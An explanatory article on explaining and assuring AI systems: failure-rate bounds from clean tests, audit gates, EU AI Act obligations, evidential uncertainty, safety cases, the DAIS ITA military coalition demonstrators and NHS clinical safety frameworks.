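In the gorilla object, the classifier labelled none of 400 photos of people "gorilla". Simple arithmetic shows how strong this evidence is, and it is easiest to follow with 300 photos.

Suppose the classifier mislabels a fraction *p* of all the photos of people that the reserve's cameras take. The probability that it labels a random one of these photos correctly is then 1 − *p*, and the probability that it labels *n* independent ones correctly is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. If *p* were 1%, the probability of 300 correct results would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 4.9%, and higher failure rates would make that result even less likely. A tester who sees no failures in 300 photos can therefore state, with 95% confidence, that the failure rate is below about 1%. The 95% describes the method, in that a tester who always reasons this way will set the bound too low in no more than about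 one test in twenty.

The general formula for the bound is 1 − 0.05^(1/n), which is close to 3/*n* for large samples.

| Tests without a failure | Upper bound on the failure rate (95% confidence) |
|---|---|
| 1 | 95% |
| 20 | 14% |
| 40 | 7% |
| 300 | 1% |
| 400 | 0.75% |
| 30,000 | 0.01% |

If the cameras photograph people 20,000 times a year, a bound of 0.75% still allows 150 photos a year in which the classifier calls a person a gorilla. One failure in 300 photos would raise the bound from 1% to about 1.6%.

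The bound holds only if the tests are independent. Automatic cameras often take bursts of photos, so many photos may show the same person. If the 400 photos show only 20 people, and the classifier treats every photo of the same person alike, the tester has in effect run 20 tests. The photos must also represent those the classifier will meet in use, and a bound for the whole set is a poor guide to the failure rate for a minority within it. If 40 of the 400 photos show people with dark skin, and the classifier makes no errors in the test, its failure rate could still be as high as 7% in that group, which Google's software mislabelled in 2015.

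The bound does not apply to counterfactuals that a tester picks by hand, however many there are. Suppose that 2% of photos of people are taken on rainy evenings, and that the classifier fails on half of those and on no others. Its overall failure rate is then 1%. A random sample of 300 photos would contain at least one failure about 95% of the time, but 300 clear daylight photos picked by a tester would contain none. The formula assumes that each test is as likely to expose a failure as a random case, and nobody knows how likely a hand-picked example is to do so.

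Picking hard cases, such as rangers who crouch in dark coats, would instead exaggerate the failure rate in ordinary use. If the classifier passed them all, that would be encouraging, but it would not show the failure rate. Hand-picked tests are better for finding faults. One failure refutes the claim that the classifier never labels a person "gorilla", and a tester who can guess where the weak points are will find one sooner than a random sample would. Adversarial examples are the most extreme form of this approach. McDermid, Jia and colleagues (2021), in *Artificial intelligence explainability*, note that developers generally use adversarial examples in training, to make a model more robust, whereas counterfactuals typically explain a model that is already fixed.

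A tester can also combine counterfactuals with random sampling. The bank's policy ignores employment gaps that ended more than a year ago. The tester could draw 300 applications at random from those with such a gap, run each one with and without it, and count the decisions that change. If none did, the tester could infer that old gaps alter fewer than about 1% of decisions on such applications. The result would cover only this edit and would not show whether other details, such as postcodes, matter. Because a language model's decisions can vary between runs, the tester should also rerun unedited applications for comparison.

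### Writing the rule down

The reserve must define failure before it can count failures. The ontology's entry that no human is a gorilla defines an error for a single photo, but the reserve must also decide how many errors it will tolerate and what else the classifier has to do. A policy might require 95% confidence that the classifier labels fewer than 1% of photos of people "gorilla" in each of four skin-tone groups, and that it finds at least 90% of gorillas. To test whether the classifier meets this policy, the reserve would need at least 300 random photos for each group, plus a sample of gorilla photos.

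The tests cannot show that 1% is the right limit. McDermid and colleagues write that technical explanation methods do not give good reasons for a decision either. These methods can show which features the system weighted most heavily, but the reasons for that weighting come from choices people made during development. For example, the developers of a self-driving car may accept more false alarms about pedestrians in order to miss fewer real ones. An assurance layer that cites a policy should therefore also record who set it and why.

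Once a policy contains numbers, a program can check each new version of the system against it. *Audit-as-code* (Muhammad, Yow and Alsenan, 2026) describes a pipeline that does this for AI releases. Developers write the policy as a versioned file, so reviewers can see any change to a threshold as a code change. Other programs collect evidence about the system, including its data, model version and performance, in a fixed format. A program called the gate then compares the evidence with the policy and returns PASS, WARN or BLOCK, with advice on what to fix.

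The gate uses two indices that run from 0 to 1. The traceability index measures whether someone can recover the exact data, code and model behind an output and reproduce that output. The explainability index measures whether explanations are faithful to the model, stable under small changes to the input, and usable by the people who receive them. The system's level of risk determines the minimum for each index.

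Suppose the gate requires a minimum of 0.6 on both the traceability and explainability indices. A lending model that scores 0.9 for traceability and 0.4 for explainability would not go into production, even though its average is 0.65, because each index has to pass separately. A policy can also include blockers, such as a leak of personal data or a breach of a fairness limit, which stop a release whatever the scores.

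Muhammad and colleagues also calculate an overall readiness score from the lower of the two indices and a risk value, using a square root to reduce the effect of extreme risk values. The score places a system on a scale from sandbox use to deployment with continuous audits. Oddly, if two systems have the same indices, the one with the higher risk value gets the higher readiness score. The actual protection comes from the thresholds and blockers.

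The researchers tested the gate on a synthetic collection of language, vision, tabular and time-series systems, and also audited some real models. They report that one bundle of evidence could support assessments under several regulatory frameworks, and that small, targeted fixes could resolve compliance problems without lowering the thresholds. They describe the pipeline as a proof of concept. Tests on synthetic systems can show that a gate applies its rules consistently, but not that the systems it passes do less harm or that 0.6 is a better threshold than 0.5.

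### What the EU AI Act requires

A policy can also come from the law. Most requirements in the EU's AI Act, published in 2024, apply to high-risk systems. These include systems for the uses listed in Annex III, such as assessing people's creditworthiness, so the Act covers the loan model. The Act distinguishes the provider, which develops a system, from the deployer, which uses it. The table shows four articles that relate to explanation, with their dates for Annex III systems.

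| Article | Requirement | Who must meet it | Applies from |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | The system can record events automatically in logs throughout its life | Provider | 2 December 2027 |
| 13 | Deployers can interpret the system's output and use it appropriately, with the help of clear instructions | Provider | 2 December 2027 |
| 14 | People can oversee the system effectively, which includes understanding its limits and overriding or stopping it | Provider | 2 December 2027 |
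| 86 | An affected person can obtain a clear and meaningful explanation of a decision | Deployer | 2 August 2026, though its present effect is doubtful |

Article 12 is about record traceability, which the agent logs described earlier would help provide. It requires nothing about a network's internal states. Article 13 is closest to the assurance layer. The European Commission's consolidated text of *Article 13* requires the instructions to state the system's purpose, its accuracy in testing, and any foreseeable circumstances that could affect that accuracy. When appropriate, they must also give its performance for particular groups of people. Information that helps explain an output is compulsory only "where applicable".

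Article 86 is closer to justification because it concerns individual decisions. Under the European Commission's text of *Article 86*, the person can ask the deployer about the role of the AI system and the main elements of the decision. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. The right does not cover systems in the Annex III category for critical infrastructure. It is unclear whether the bank's letter would be enough, because it gave a true reason that was not the agent's.

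Under the original timetable, all four articles would have applied to the loan model by August 2026. In July 2026, the European Union adopted an amending regulation, the Digital Omnibus on AI, which postponed Articles 12 to 14. For AI in products already covered by certain EU safety laws, such as medical devices, the new date is 2 August 2028. One reason for the delay was a shortage of technical standards. Providers that follow an official standard are presumed to comply with the Act. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, only one such standard for high-risk systems, on quality management, had appeared by then.

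The amending regulation did not change Article 86 or postpone the part of the Act that contains it, so the general starting date of 2 August 2026 still applies. The *Enlightenment 4.0 Consumer manual* (2025) from Austria's social affairs ministry (Sozialministerium) gave the same date before the amendment. But the Article 86 right covers only high-risk systems, and the rules the EU postponed include those for classifying systems as high-risk. The amended Article 111 also exempts most operators of high-risk systems that reach the market before the postponed rules take effect, unless the design changes significantly afterwards. Read literally, this exemption would cover any lending model in use today.

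As of December 2026, Articles 12, 13 and 14 do not yet apply. Article 86 formally applies, but a bank could argue that it does not yet owe anyone an explanation under that article. A refused applicant may have a firmer claim under EU data protection law, which already entitles people to meaningful information about the logic of certain automated decisions. Article 86 does not apply where other EU law already provides the right to an explanation.

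### Stating how uncertain the system is

A failure rate describes a whole population of photos. A ranger with an infrared photo from last night also needs to know whether the classifier has any basis for judging that photo. Ordinary classifiers give only a probability for each label, and a probability of 0.5 can mean either that the photo contains strong evidence both ways or that the training data included nothing like it. The second case is epistemic uncertainty, which comes from lack of knowledge and shrinks with more data.

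Evidential deep learning, which Murat Sensoy, Lance Kaplan and Melih Kandemir introduced in 2018, tries to separate these cases. For each of *K* classes, the network outputs an amount of evidence, eₖ, which is zero or more. The method adds 1 to each amount and sums the results:

S = Σₖ (eₖ + 1)

The belief in class *k* is eₖ/S, and the uncertainty is K/S. The beliefs and the uncertainty add up to 1. The probability of class *k* is (eₖ + 1)/S, which is the belief in that class plus an equal share of the uncertainty.

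Suppose the network has two classes, "gorilla" and "human", and assigns evidence of 8 to "gorilla" and 0 to "human". Then S = 9 + 1 = 10, the belief in "gorilla" is 8/10 = 0.8, and the uncertainty is 2/10 = 0.2. The table compares this result with those for a photo with equal evidence for both classes and a photo with no evidence for either.

| Evidence (gorilla, human) | Belief in "gorilla" | Belief in "human" | Uncertainty | Probability of "gorilla" |
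|---|---|---|---|---|
| (8, 0) | 0.8 | 0 | 0.2 | 0.9 |
| (8, 8) | 0.44 | 0.44 | 0.11 | 0.5 |
| (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |

The last two photos have the same probabilities but very different uncertainties. More training might help with the photo that contains no evidence, while the photo with conflicting evidence may be ambiguous to anyone.

A user can also discount the result if its source is not fully reliable, using a method from subjective logic, which treats uncertainty as a separate quantity. Suppose the first photo comes from a neighbouring reserve whose system the ranger trusts at 0.8. The ranger multiplies the belief by the trust, 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64, and assigns the rest to uncertainty, which rises to 0.36. The belief in "human" stays at 0, because doubts about a source are not evidence for the opposite conclusion. The probability of "gorilla" falls from 0.9 to 0.64 + 0.36/2 = 0.82.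 The trust value needs its own support, such as the neighbouring system's record on photos that people have checked.

The harder problem is whether the network's evidence means what its name suggests. Training photos have labels, but nobody can label them with the correct amount of evidence, so the network has to learn it indirectly. Apart from a penalty, the 2018 method minimises this loss for each photo:

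Σₖ (yₖ − pₖ)² + Σₖ pₖ(1 − pₖ)/(S + 1)

Here pₖ is the probability of class *k*, and yₖ is 1 for the correct label and 0 for the others. If the evidence increases from (8, 0) to (89, 9), the probabilities remain 0.9 and 0.1, so the first sum does not change. But S rises from 10 to 100, and the second sum falls from about 0.016 to 0.002. The loss can therefore fall when the network outputs more evidence for the same prediction, regardless of how many photos it was trained on. The penalty discourages evidence for wrong labels, but developers choose its strength.

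Viktor Bengs, Eyke Hüllermeier and Willem Waegeman showed in 2022 that training of this kind does not reward a network for estimating its epistemic uncertainty accurately. In 2024, Mira Jürgens and colleagues compared the estimated uncertainty with how much predictions varied between networks trained on different samples of data, and found that the two did not match. Also in 2024, Maohao Shen and colleagues found that the estimated uncertainty does not disappear even with unlimited data, as epistemic uncertainty should. They argued that these methods work more like detectors of unfamiliar inputs.

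Such a detector would still help the ranger, but the figure of 0.2 does not measure how much the network has left to learn. The reserve should test how useful the figure is by running infrared and other unusual photos through the classifier and checking whether the errors are concentrated where the uncertainty is high.

### Building an assurance case

Someone still has to argue from the test results, the policy and the uncertainty figures to a conclusion about the classifier. An assurance case sets out that argument so that others can challenge it. When the goal is safety, engineers call it a safety case. Safety cases are well established in aviation, rail and nuclear power, and the UK health service requires one for clinical software.

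Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems*, use a common format with three parts. A claim is a statement about the system that is either true or false. Evidence is material that establishes facts, such as test results. An argument is the reasoning that connects the evidence to the claim. Engineers usually break the main claim into smaller ones that are easier to support. For the reserve, the main claim might be that the classifier is good enough for counting gorillas there, with these claims beneath it:

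| Claim | Argument | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Fewer than 1% of photos of people receive the label "gorilla" | A clean random sample limits the failure rate | 300 random photos for each group, with no failures |
| The classifier relies on the animal, not on the feeding platform | If it relied on the platform, hiding the platform would lower the score | Saliency maps and masking tests for a random sample of gorilla photos |
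| Rangers catch most errors on unfamiliar photos | Errors are concentrated among photos with high uncertainty, which rangers review | Error rates at each level of uncertainty, and records of the reviews |

The format shows a critic where to object. For example, the photos in the top row may all date from the dry season, or the rangers may be too busy to review what the classifier passes to them. A critic could also object that the three claims are incomplete, since none of them concerns how many gorillas the classifier misses.

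Lee and colleagues argue that AI undermines several assumptions behind traditional safety cases. Engineers build an aircraft control system to a specification, but they discover many of a large AI model's abilities only after training. Often there is no agreed correct answer to test against, so developers argue that a system is no worse than whatever it replaces, which may never have been formally assessed. If the reserve's classifier replaced volunteers who counted by eye, the comparison would mean little unless someone had measured the volunteers' errors. Finally, an outside supplier may update the model without notice, so the evidence describes a system no longer in use.

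Lee and colleagues respond with reusable templates and with a case that developers keep updating from new tests and monitoring. They illustrate the approach with a government system that evaluates tenders. They also classify the possible parts of a case, including types of argument (such as comparative, causal and risk-based) and types of evidence (such as tests, expert judgement, formal methods and mechanistic evidence). A saliency map or a neural circuit would probably count as mechanistic evidence for a causal argument, like the one about the feeding platform.

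An explanation is most useful in an assurance case when it reveals something that test scores do not. McDermid and colleagues at the University of York give an example from intensive care. They trained two neural networks of different designs on 1,839 hospital admissions to predict whether a patient would be ready to come off a ventilator within the next hour. On 231 other admissions, the networks were 86.5% and 87.1% accurate, so accuracy gave little reason to prefer either one.

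The researchers then applied DeepLIFT, which scores each input's importance by comparing the activity of a network's neurons with their activity for a neutral reference input. In the slightly less accurate network, ethnicity, gender and age had almost no importance. It relied more on facts a clinician would consider, such as the depth of the patient's breaths and the ventilator's settings. Age and gender were more important in the other network.

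The accuracy figures alone would give a regulator no reason to prefer either network. McDermid and colleagues warn against concluding that the first network is less biased, because a model that ignores gender can still treat men and women unequally through other information in their records. In an assurance case, the DeepLIFT results would support a claim about which inputs the network relies on, but a claim about fairness would need error rates for each group. The results are also reliable only if DeepLIFT accurately reflects how these networks use their inputs.

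McDermid and colleagues think explanations may play a larger part in assurance in future, because checks on machine learning are unlikely to become as rigorous as those on conventional software. They may be right, but a shortage of other evidence does not make explanations stronger evidence.

Guidance from the Centre for Assuring Autonomy, also at York, sets developers the objective of being able to explain a system's decisions when required. It lists four purposes: to justify a decision to an assessor or regulator, to correct errors during training, to improve performance, and to discover what has most influence on learning. The objective concerns only the ability to provide explanations, so a system that makes bad decisions could still meet it if those decisions can be clearly explained.

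The main limit for an assurance case is that explaining one decision cannot support a claim about all decisions. Photo 0417 is a single test, and one success rules out only failure rates above 95%. Even a perfect account of why the classifier got this photo right does not improve that figure, because another photo may activate different parts of the network. McDermid and colleagues likewise say that a regulator deciding whether to approve a system needs explanations of its data and of the model as a whole, and they list explanations of single predictions as not applicable. One decision can still refute a general claim, however. If a faithful map shows the classifier relying on the feeding platform in photo 0417, the claim that it relies only on the animal is false.

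A developer can support a general claim about a readable model, such as a table of points for loans, by explaining the model itself. For a neural network, the developer can instead explain a random sample of decisions. Suppose the maps for 300 random gorilla photos never mark the platform. If the maps always revealed reliance on the platform, the classifier would rely on it in fewer than about 1% of such photos. If they revealed it only half the time, the bound would double to 2%. The developer can estimate this detection rate by training a second classifier to rely on the platform and counting how often its maps mark the platform.

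## Use in military surveillance and coalition operations

A soldier who gains access to an ally's camera during an operation may have minutes to decide whether to believe the AI service attached to it, rather than months to test it. Preece, Tomsett and several colleagues worked on this problem in a research programme, the Distributed Analytics and Information Sciences International Technology Alliance (DAIS ITA).

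The DAIS ITA programme ran from 2016 to 2021, according to its *Final Report* (2021). It brought the US Army Research Laboratory and the UK's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory together with universities and companies, in a consortium led by IBM. About 70 researchers and 36 doctoral students took part. They did basic research, so they mainly produced papers, software and early demonstrators. Explanation was a small part of the programme, which also covered subjects such as military computer networks and the spread of attitudes through social groups.

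### Borrowed AI services

Allies in a coalition pool their sensors, analysts and software. Preece, Cerutti and colleagues began with a US Army concept called layered ISR (intelligence, surveillance and reconnaissance), which combines overlapping sources such as remote sensors, human informants and special forces. The layers in that phrase are sources of information, not parts of an explanation. Tomsett and colleagues list four difficulties for AI in this setting:

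- **Little usable data.** A coalition may collect a great deal of data during an operation but lack the time to clean and label it for retraining.
- **Changing conditions.** The situation can change so much that new data no longer resembles the training data.
- **Deception.** Adversaries may manipulate data to confuse the AI and the people who rely on it.
- **Unfamiliar services.** Networks are slow and unreliable, so AI services run on low-power devices near the sensors. The services an analyst can reach depend on location, the state of the network and other people's priorities.

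Scarce data, changing conditions and deception can make a service less reliable than its test results suggest. Analysts also have little chance to learn from experience where each service goes wrong, because the available services keep changing. Tomsett and colleagues therefore called for rapid trust calibration, in which a person quickly adjusts their reliance on a system to match its reliability in each case. They proposed that each output come with an explanation, to show what the system has learned, and an estimate of uncertainty, to show what it hasn't.

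Some potential users wanted similar information. *Human-Agent Knowledge Fusion* (Braines, 2024) describes a one-day workshop with 19 participants, including nine serving British officers and three government scientific advisers. Their ideas for future AI assistants included showing where data came from and how confident the system was. Participants rarely discussed explainable AI itself, but often mentioned explanations when discussing communication and trust. They also expected that an AI system could always explain itself, although the technical experts present knew this is not always possible without extra work. Braines cautions that such a small group may not represent the armed forces as a whole.

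### Two camouflaged vehicles

Tomsett and colleagues illustrate rapid trust calibration with an analyst who watches for enemy vehicles through a forward camera. A neural network identifies each vehicle's type. When the network labels one, the explanation shows that it focused on the camouflage pattern. The analyst knows that the enemy uses several patterns and doesn't reserve any for a particular type of vehicle, so the label may well be wrong.

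The explanation helps because the analyst has information about the enemy that the network lacks. Someone without that information might take the marks on the camouflage as a sign that the network had analysed the vehicle closely.

Another vehicle appears in a camouflage pattern that the enemy has just introduced. The network converts each image into a position in an internal space, where boundaries learned from the training images separate the types of vehicle. An image unlike the training images can land in a region that has no real meaning. The network still assigns a label, and a saliency method still produces a map. The map might even mark the turret and tracks, as an analyst would hope, although the label has no sound basis.

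Tomsett and colleagues conclude that an explanation alone could mislead the analyst in this case. If the network's output also shows high epistemic uncertainty, the analyst has a reason to disregard both the label and the map. But uncertainty alone might not have exposed the problem with the other vehicle, because its camouflage was familiar and the network could have classified it with high confidence.

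Tomsett and colleagues call this thought experiment "somewhat contrived and overly simplified". It assumes that the network can recognise unfamiliar input, but later criticisms of evidential learning, one of the methods they recommend, show that this is hard to guarantee. They also point out that an input can be unfamiliar because it has a new feature or because it combines known features in a new way. An analyst might respond differently to new paint than to familiar paint on an unexpected vehicle, but researchers had only begun to work on explanations that distinguish the two.

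The analyst needs to know how dangerous the vehicle is, and even a correct label may not show this. Tomsett and colleagues note that the network learns from images and does not represent what a vehicle can do. It may confuse two vehicles that look alike but pose very different threats. An ontology listing each vehicle's weapons could help by showing when a likely confusion matters.

### A dance in the marketplace

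The 2019 paper by Preece, Cerutti and colleagues applies all three layers to one event. AI services monitor video from civilian security cameras in a public marketplace in a crowded city, looking for particular activities. They detect unusual, apparently violent movement. The coalition's system then looks for other evidence and retrieves recent audio from microphones in the marketplace, which contains rhythmic chanting. Together, the movement and the chanting indicate a harmless dance ritual specific to the region.

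| Layer | Contents in the 2019 paper | What an analyst could learn from it |
|---|---|---|
| Traceability | The features of the video and sound that mattered most, with the "violent" motions separated from static appearance | Which movements and sounds influenced the system |
| Justification | The inference that the activity is not a threat | Why movement that looked violent is harmless |
| Assurance | Evidence that the system considered both harmless and aggressive explanations, possibly expressed as uncertainty | How likely violence still is |

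The traceability layer cannot show whether the crowd is dancing or fighting, since a saliency map could highlight swinging arms in either case. Chanting does not distinguish them either, because rioters also chant. The conclusion depends on knowing that people in this region chant during this dance.

The scenario comes from an earlier paper by Lance Kaplan and colleagues, in which the machine did not have this knowledge and passed the video and sound to an experienced person, who recognised the ritual. Preece, Cerutti and colleagues acknowledge this, but they assume that a machine could make the inference when they fill in the justification layer. If a person made it instead, the layer would have to contain that person's reason. It should also identify the person, so that anyone who doubted the conclusion would know whom to ask.

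The assurance layer contains only counterfactuals and uncertainty, not policy. If the system puts the probability of a dance at 90%, an analyst still needs rules for whether a 10% chance of violence justifies sending a patrol and who may cancel the alert. The layer also covers only this event. To show that the system generally does the right thing, a tester would need recordings of many dances and fights, including fights with chanting. By the arithmetic for the gorilla photos, the system would have to classify about 300 random recordings of fights without an error to support a claim that it mistakes fewer than 1% of fights for dances. A coalition that has just arrived in a city would want assurance because it has little data, but for the same reason it is unlikely to have these recordings.

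Deception is a further problem. Preece, Braines and colleagues (2021) report in *Coalition Situational Understanding Via Adaptive, Trusted and Resilient Distributed Artificial Intelligence Analytics* that combining several kinds of sensor data makes their system much harder to attack. This is plausible when the system needs every sensor to agree. But in the marketplace example, the sound overrides a warning from the video, so an attacker might only need to play a recording of the chant during a real assault.

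### Events and explanations on a map

Barrett-Powell and colleagues built the Situational Understanding Explorer (SUE) in 2020 as a platform for experiments and demonstrations. They list layered explanations among its requirements, and designed it so that developers could plug in different parts of an explanation.

SUE shows the positions of cameras, microphones and other sensors on a city map, and users can display a flag for the country that owns each one. When a service detects an event, a circle on the map marks roughly where it happened. The circle's colour ranges from blue, for nothing significant, through yellow and amber to red, for a strong belief that something important to the user is happening. Users can click on the map or type requests into a chat panel.

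In one demonstration, the system detects a shooting. The user can open the event and see the video with red over the gunman and none over a passer-by. Selective relevance, the filter that separates motion from appearance, produces these marks. SUE also compares how much the video and sound contributed and presents the stronger one. Here it chooses the video because the gunshots in the clip occur out of context and so count for less. The comparison suggests which recording the user should check first.

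SUE can also combine several events into one. Red lines on the map connect the parts, a timeline shows their order, and the user can open the rule-based reasoning that links them. This reasoning works much like DeepProbCEP. In *Coalition situational understanding via explainable neuro-symbolic reasoning and learning*, Preece, Braines and colleagues (2021) explain that combining neural networks with rules is useful in practice because the networks need many training examples, and examples of the situations that matter to a coalition are usually sparse.

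By late 2020, researchers had used SUE in two demonstrations that combined several of the programme's technologies. They streamed in video and sound that they had recorded earlier at live exercises. Nobody used the platform to make decisions during those exercises. Barrett-Powell and colleagues planned to measure the value of layered explanations in experiments with people.

### Telling the system what it doesn't know

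A borrowed service may also need local knowledge, such as the meaning of the chant in the marketplace. Cogni-Sketch, an environment developed mainly at IBM, lets people and software add to a shared diagram of connected items, such as sensors, events and explanations. Its designers wanted information to flow both ways, with the system able to account for its outputs ("explainability") and to accept new knowledge from a person ("tellability").

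*Towards human-agent knowledge fusion (HAKF) in support of distributed coalition teams* (Braines, Cerutti and colleagues, 2020) describes a user who connects a nightclub camera feed to a classifier trained on UCF-101, a dataset of sports and other activities. The classifier often outputs the labels "shotput" and "hammer throw". There is no time to retrain it, so the user marks these labels as normal for this camera, and later stages of the system ignore them.

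This reduces false alarms but could cause the system to miss real threats. If someone in the club swung a weapon and the classifier called it "hammer throw", the system would discard the warning. The user can open a saliency map to see what prompted a label, which might help them decide whether it is safe to ignore. Braines and colleagues do not apply the three-layer scheme in this paper, and they were still planning their evaluation.

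### An attack on a fictional city

The programme's fullest demonstration of Cogni-Sketch takes place in Anglova, a fictional setting from a NATO exercise. Researchers invented a series of threats and attacks against a community in its city. Braines connected four services to Cogni-Sketch that colleagues had developed separately:

| Service | Detection | Explanation | Stated confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
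| Video and sound | A gunman | Marks on the gunman's arm and on the sound of the shots | "Likely, some confidence" |
| Social media | A threat of violence | The threatening words in red | "Likely, some confidence" |
| Rules | "Violence in Anglova City" | Links to the events that triggered the rule | At first, "Likely, with low confidence" |
| Microphone | An explosion | A linked explanation and the original recording | "Very likely, certain" |

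The wording has two parts because the underlying numbers separate probability from epistemic uncertainty. Users can open the numbers if they need them. The analyst is British, but the local Anglovan authorities run the camera that detects the gunman, so Cogni-Sketch discounts the result to 80%. It keeps the original estimate beside the discounted one and records the reason for the change.

As with the photo from the neighbouring reserve, the discount turns part of the belief into uncertainty. The analyst can therefore still call the event "likely", but should be less confident in that judgement.

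Recording the discount lets an analyst challenge it. The discount is crude because it depends on the partner's nationality, not on how well the particular camera or service has performed, so a good camera and a faulty one from the same partner would receive the same discount.

After the shooting, the analyst suspects that violence is escalating. There is no time or data to train a network to recognise this, so an operator adds a rule to the monitoring service as code. When the social media service detects a threat, the rule combines it with the shooting to produce the conclusion "Violence in Anglova City". The explosion later increases the system's confidence in it.

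Here, the links between events partly serve as a justification layer, since they show what led to the conclusion. But the conclusion also depends on a suspicion the analyst already had. Someone who joined the team later could mistake the conclusion for independent confirmation of that suspicion unless the explanation showed who wrote the rule, when and why. The events may not be independent either. For example, an angry post might be a reaction to the shooting and not a sign of another attack.

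The demonstration showed that the services could work together. Connecting them took only a few days, but they handled a fixed set of test data that the researchers had prepared. The researchers arranged the diagram by hand because automatic layouts were hard to read. The software also accepted each new item automatically, although in a real operation an analyst might want to review it first. Nobody measured whether the detections were accurate or whether the explanations improved anyone's decisions.

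### Tests on working sensors

Braines then tried Cogni-Sketch with a live webcam at home during the Covid-19 restrictions. He defined "breakfast" as the appearance of a person, a piece of fruit and a cup within a short period. It ended when the person left the picture. An existing program detected the objects, and a separate service applied the rule. Cogni-Sketch displayed each detected object with the part of the image it came from.

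The test showed that a user could connect a real sensor, write a rule and get results in real time. It included no formal assessment, and a test with one webcam in a home cannot reproduce a poor network or a deliberate attempt to deceive the system.

The programme also developed AI for the small computers that armed forces can place close to their sensors. DAIS ITA lists its explanations of video and sound, and its uncertainty estimates, as working in real time on such equipment. Speed matters because DAIS ITA's *Adapting Artificial Intelligence Systems to Recognise New Patterns of Distributed Activity* calls for systems that recognise patterns across time and place in near real time, without too many false alarms. A fast explanation can still be wrong, so explanations need to be tested for faithfulness as well as speed.

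### When a partner withholds part of the explanation

The traceability layer requires access to a model's internal states, which one country may not want to give another. Even a video feed can reveal too much, as in Braines and colleagues' example of a camera on an unmanned vehicle whose location is secret. They suggest that software agents could negotiate terms for sharing the feed, such as a time delay.

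An explanation object could help by letting the owner release some layers and withhold others. But a British analyst who received the justification without the traceability layer could not check it against the partner's model. The analyst would have to trust the partner's account or look for other evidence.

Explanations can help an enemy too. DAIS ITA's list of achievements includes work on defending against adversaries who use AI explanations to develop attacks. In the camouflage example, an enemy who obtained the saliency map would learn that repainting a vehicle might change its label. A coalition therefore also has to decide who may see each layer, since an enemy could exploit the weaknesses that explanations reveal to allies.

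### How much of the scheme exists

SUE and Cogni-Sketch together contain parts of all three layers:

| Part of the scheme | What researchers demonstrated | What the demonstrations lacked |
|---|---|---|
| Traceability | Saliency maps for video and sound, and highlighted words in social media posts | Checks that these reflected what the networks had learned |
| Justification | Rules and links that explain combinations of events | Written reasons for single labels, such as why a person counts as a gunman |
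| Assurance | Uncertainty estimates and a discount for a partner's service | A policy, counterfactuals, and evidence of general reliability |
| Links | Connections from an event to its data, explanation and uncertainty | Tested links between one layer and the next |

Traceability is the most complete layer and assurance is the least complete. Cogni-Sketch uses ontologies, which it presents to users as palettes of items they can add to the diagram. A palette can define a gunman as a kind of event, but this only organises information. It doesn't provide the standard that the assurance layer needs so that someone can judge the system's behaviour.

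Neither tool produces the single explanation object that Preece and colleagues proposed. The cluster of items around an event in Cogni-Sketch comes closest, because it keeps the recording, the explanation and the uncertainty together and lets a user hide whatever isn't relevant. Both demonstrations mainly served analysts and operators monitoring a situation, rather than an investigator who later has to establish why a patrol fired on a crowd.

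The programme described the work as early research. DAIS ITA's *Cogni-Sketch* rates the software at technology readiness level 3 to 4, on a scale where level 9 means proven in operation, and identifies testing the software's value to different teams as the next step. DAIS ITA's *Achieving Rapid Trust of Adaptable Artificial Intelligence Systems* likewise offers design requirements and a framework for military AI, not a finished product.

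According to the programme's final report, several of its results were moving into civil and military development programmes. But the programme produced hundreds of publications on many subjects, so this is weak evidence that anyone adopted its work on explanation. IBM released Cogni-Sketch as open-source software, and Braines later tested it with twelve people who analysed social media posts. That study examined how people make sense of information rather than layered explanations.

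As of December 2026, there appears to be no public account of armed forces using SUE, Cogni-Sketch or three-layer explanations in an operation. Military projects are often secret, so unreported use is possible.

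## Use in hospitals, road vehicles and robots

None of the schemes below applies the three-layer proposal. The Explainability-Enabled Clinical Safety Framework, for the UK's health service, and TRACE, a framework for robots, each contain parts that could fill one or more of the layers, but neither cites Preece and colleagues. A systematic review of research on self-driving cars defines traceability and justifiability in its own way and does not combine them in a single explanation.

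### Safety documents in the NHS

Two safety standards apply to software that the National Health Service (NHS) uses in England. DCB0129 covers the manufacturers of health IT systems, and DCB0160 covers the organisations that use them, such as hospital trusts. Both require a documented process for managing risks to patients. According to NHS England's *National review of clinical risk management standards DCB0129 and DCB0160*, a manufacturer must also appoint a clinical safety officer.

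The hazard log and the clinical safety case are the most important of the documents for explanation. The hazard log lists how the software could harm patients, with the controls for each hazard and the supporting evidence. The clinical safety case, a type of assurance case, contains the argument that the remaining risks are acceptable.

The standards date from 2009 and the current versions from 2018. Health and care bodies must "have regard to" them, which is weaker than a duty to comply. Recent legislation would allow a revised version to impose that duty on these bodies and their suppliers. NHS England admits that the standards do not adequately address the risks of AI. It is reviewing them, and its public consultation closed on 11 September 2026, according to NHS England's *Clinical Risk Management*.

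Robert Gigiu, a nurse and independent researcher, has proposed a way to fit AI into the existing documents. As Gigiu (2025), in *Embedding Explainable AI in NHS Clinical Safety*, explains, the standards assume that software follows fixed logic and gives the same output whenever it receives the same input. The Explainability-Enabled Clinical Safety Framework (ECSF) therefore adds explanations to the evidence at five checkpoints:

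| Checkpoint | Explanations | Where they go |
|---|---|---|
| Hazard identification | Which inputs influence the model most overall, and signs of bias | Hazard log |
| Validation | Explanations of individual predictions, and counterfactual checks | Risk management file and safety case |
| Clinical evaluation | Heat maps, contrasting cases and other explanations that clinicians have tried out | Clinical evaluation report; any new risks go in the hazard log |
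| Risk control | A summary of the earlier findings, and records that link them to the safety argument | Safety case |
| Monitoring after release | Changes over time in which inputs matter | Surveillance plan and reports |

A developer can find out which inputs matter overall by combining SHAP values from many patients, or by scrambling one input at a time and measuring how much the model's output changes. For individual patients, Gigiu suggests SHAP, LIME and saliency maps.

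The ECSF goes further than the examples by Preece and colleagues in one respect. Their assurance layers cite no policy, whereas Gigiu matches explanations to specific sections of DCB0129, such as the one on identifying hazards. The framework also gives different people different parts of the evidence, which is close to the idea of the explanation object: clinicians get simplified explanations, safety officers get audit trails and developers get technical diagnostics.

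Gigiu uses a looser notion of traceability that includes LIME and summaries of a language model's chain of thought, neither of which would qualify for the traceability layer.

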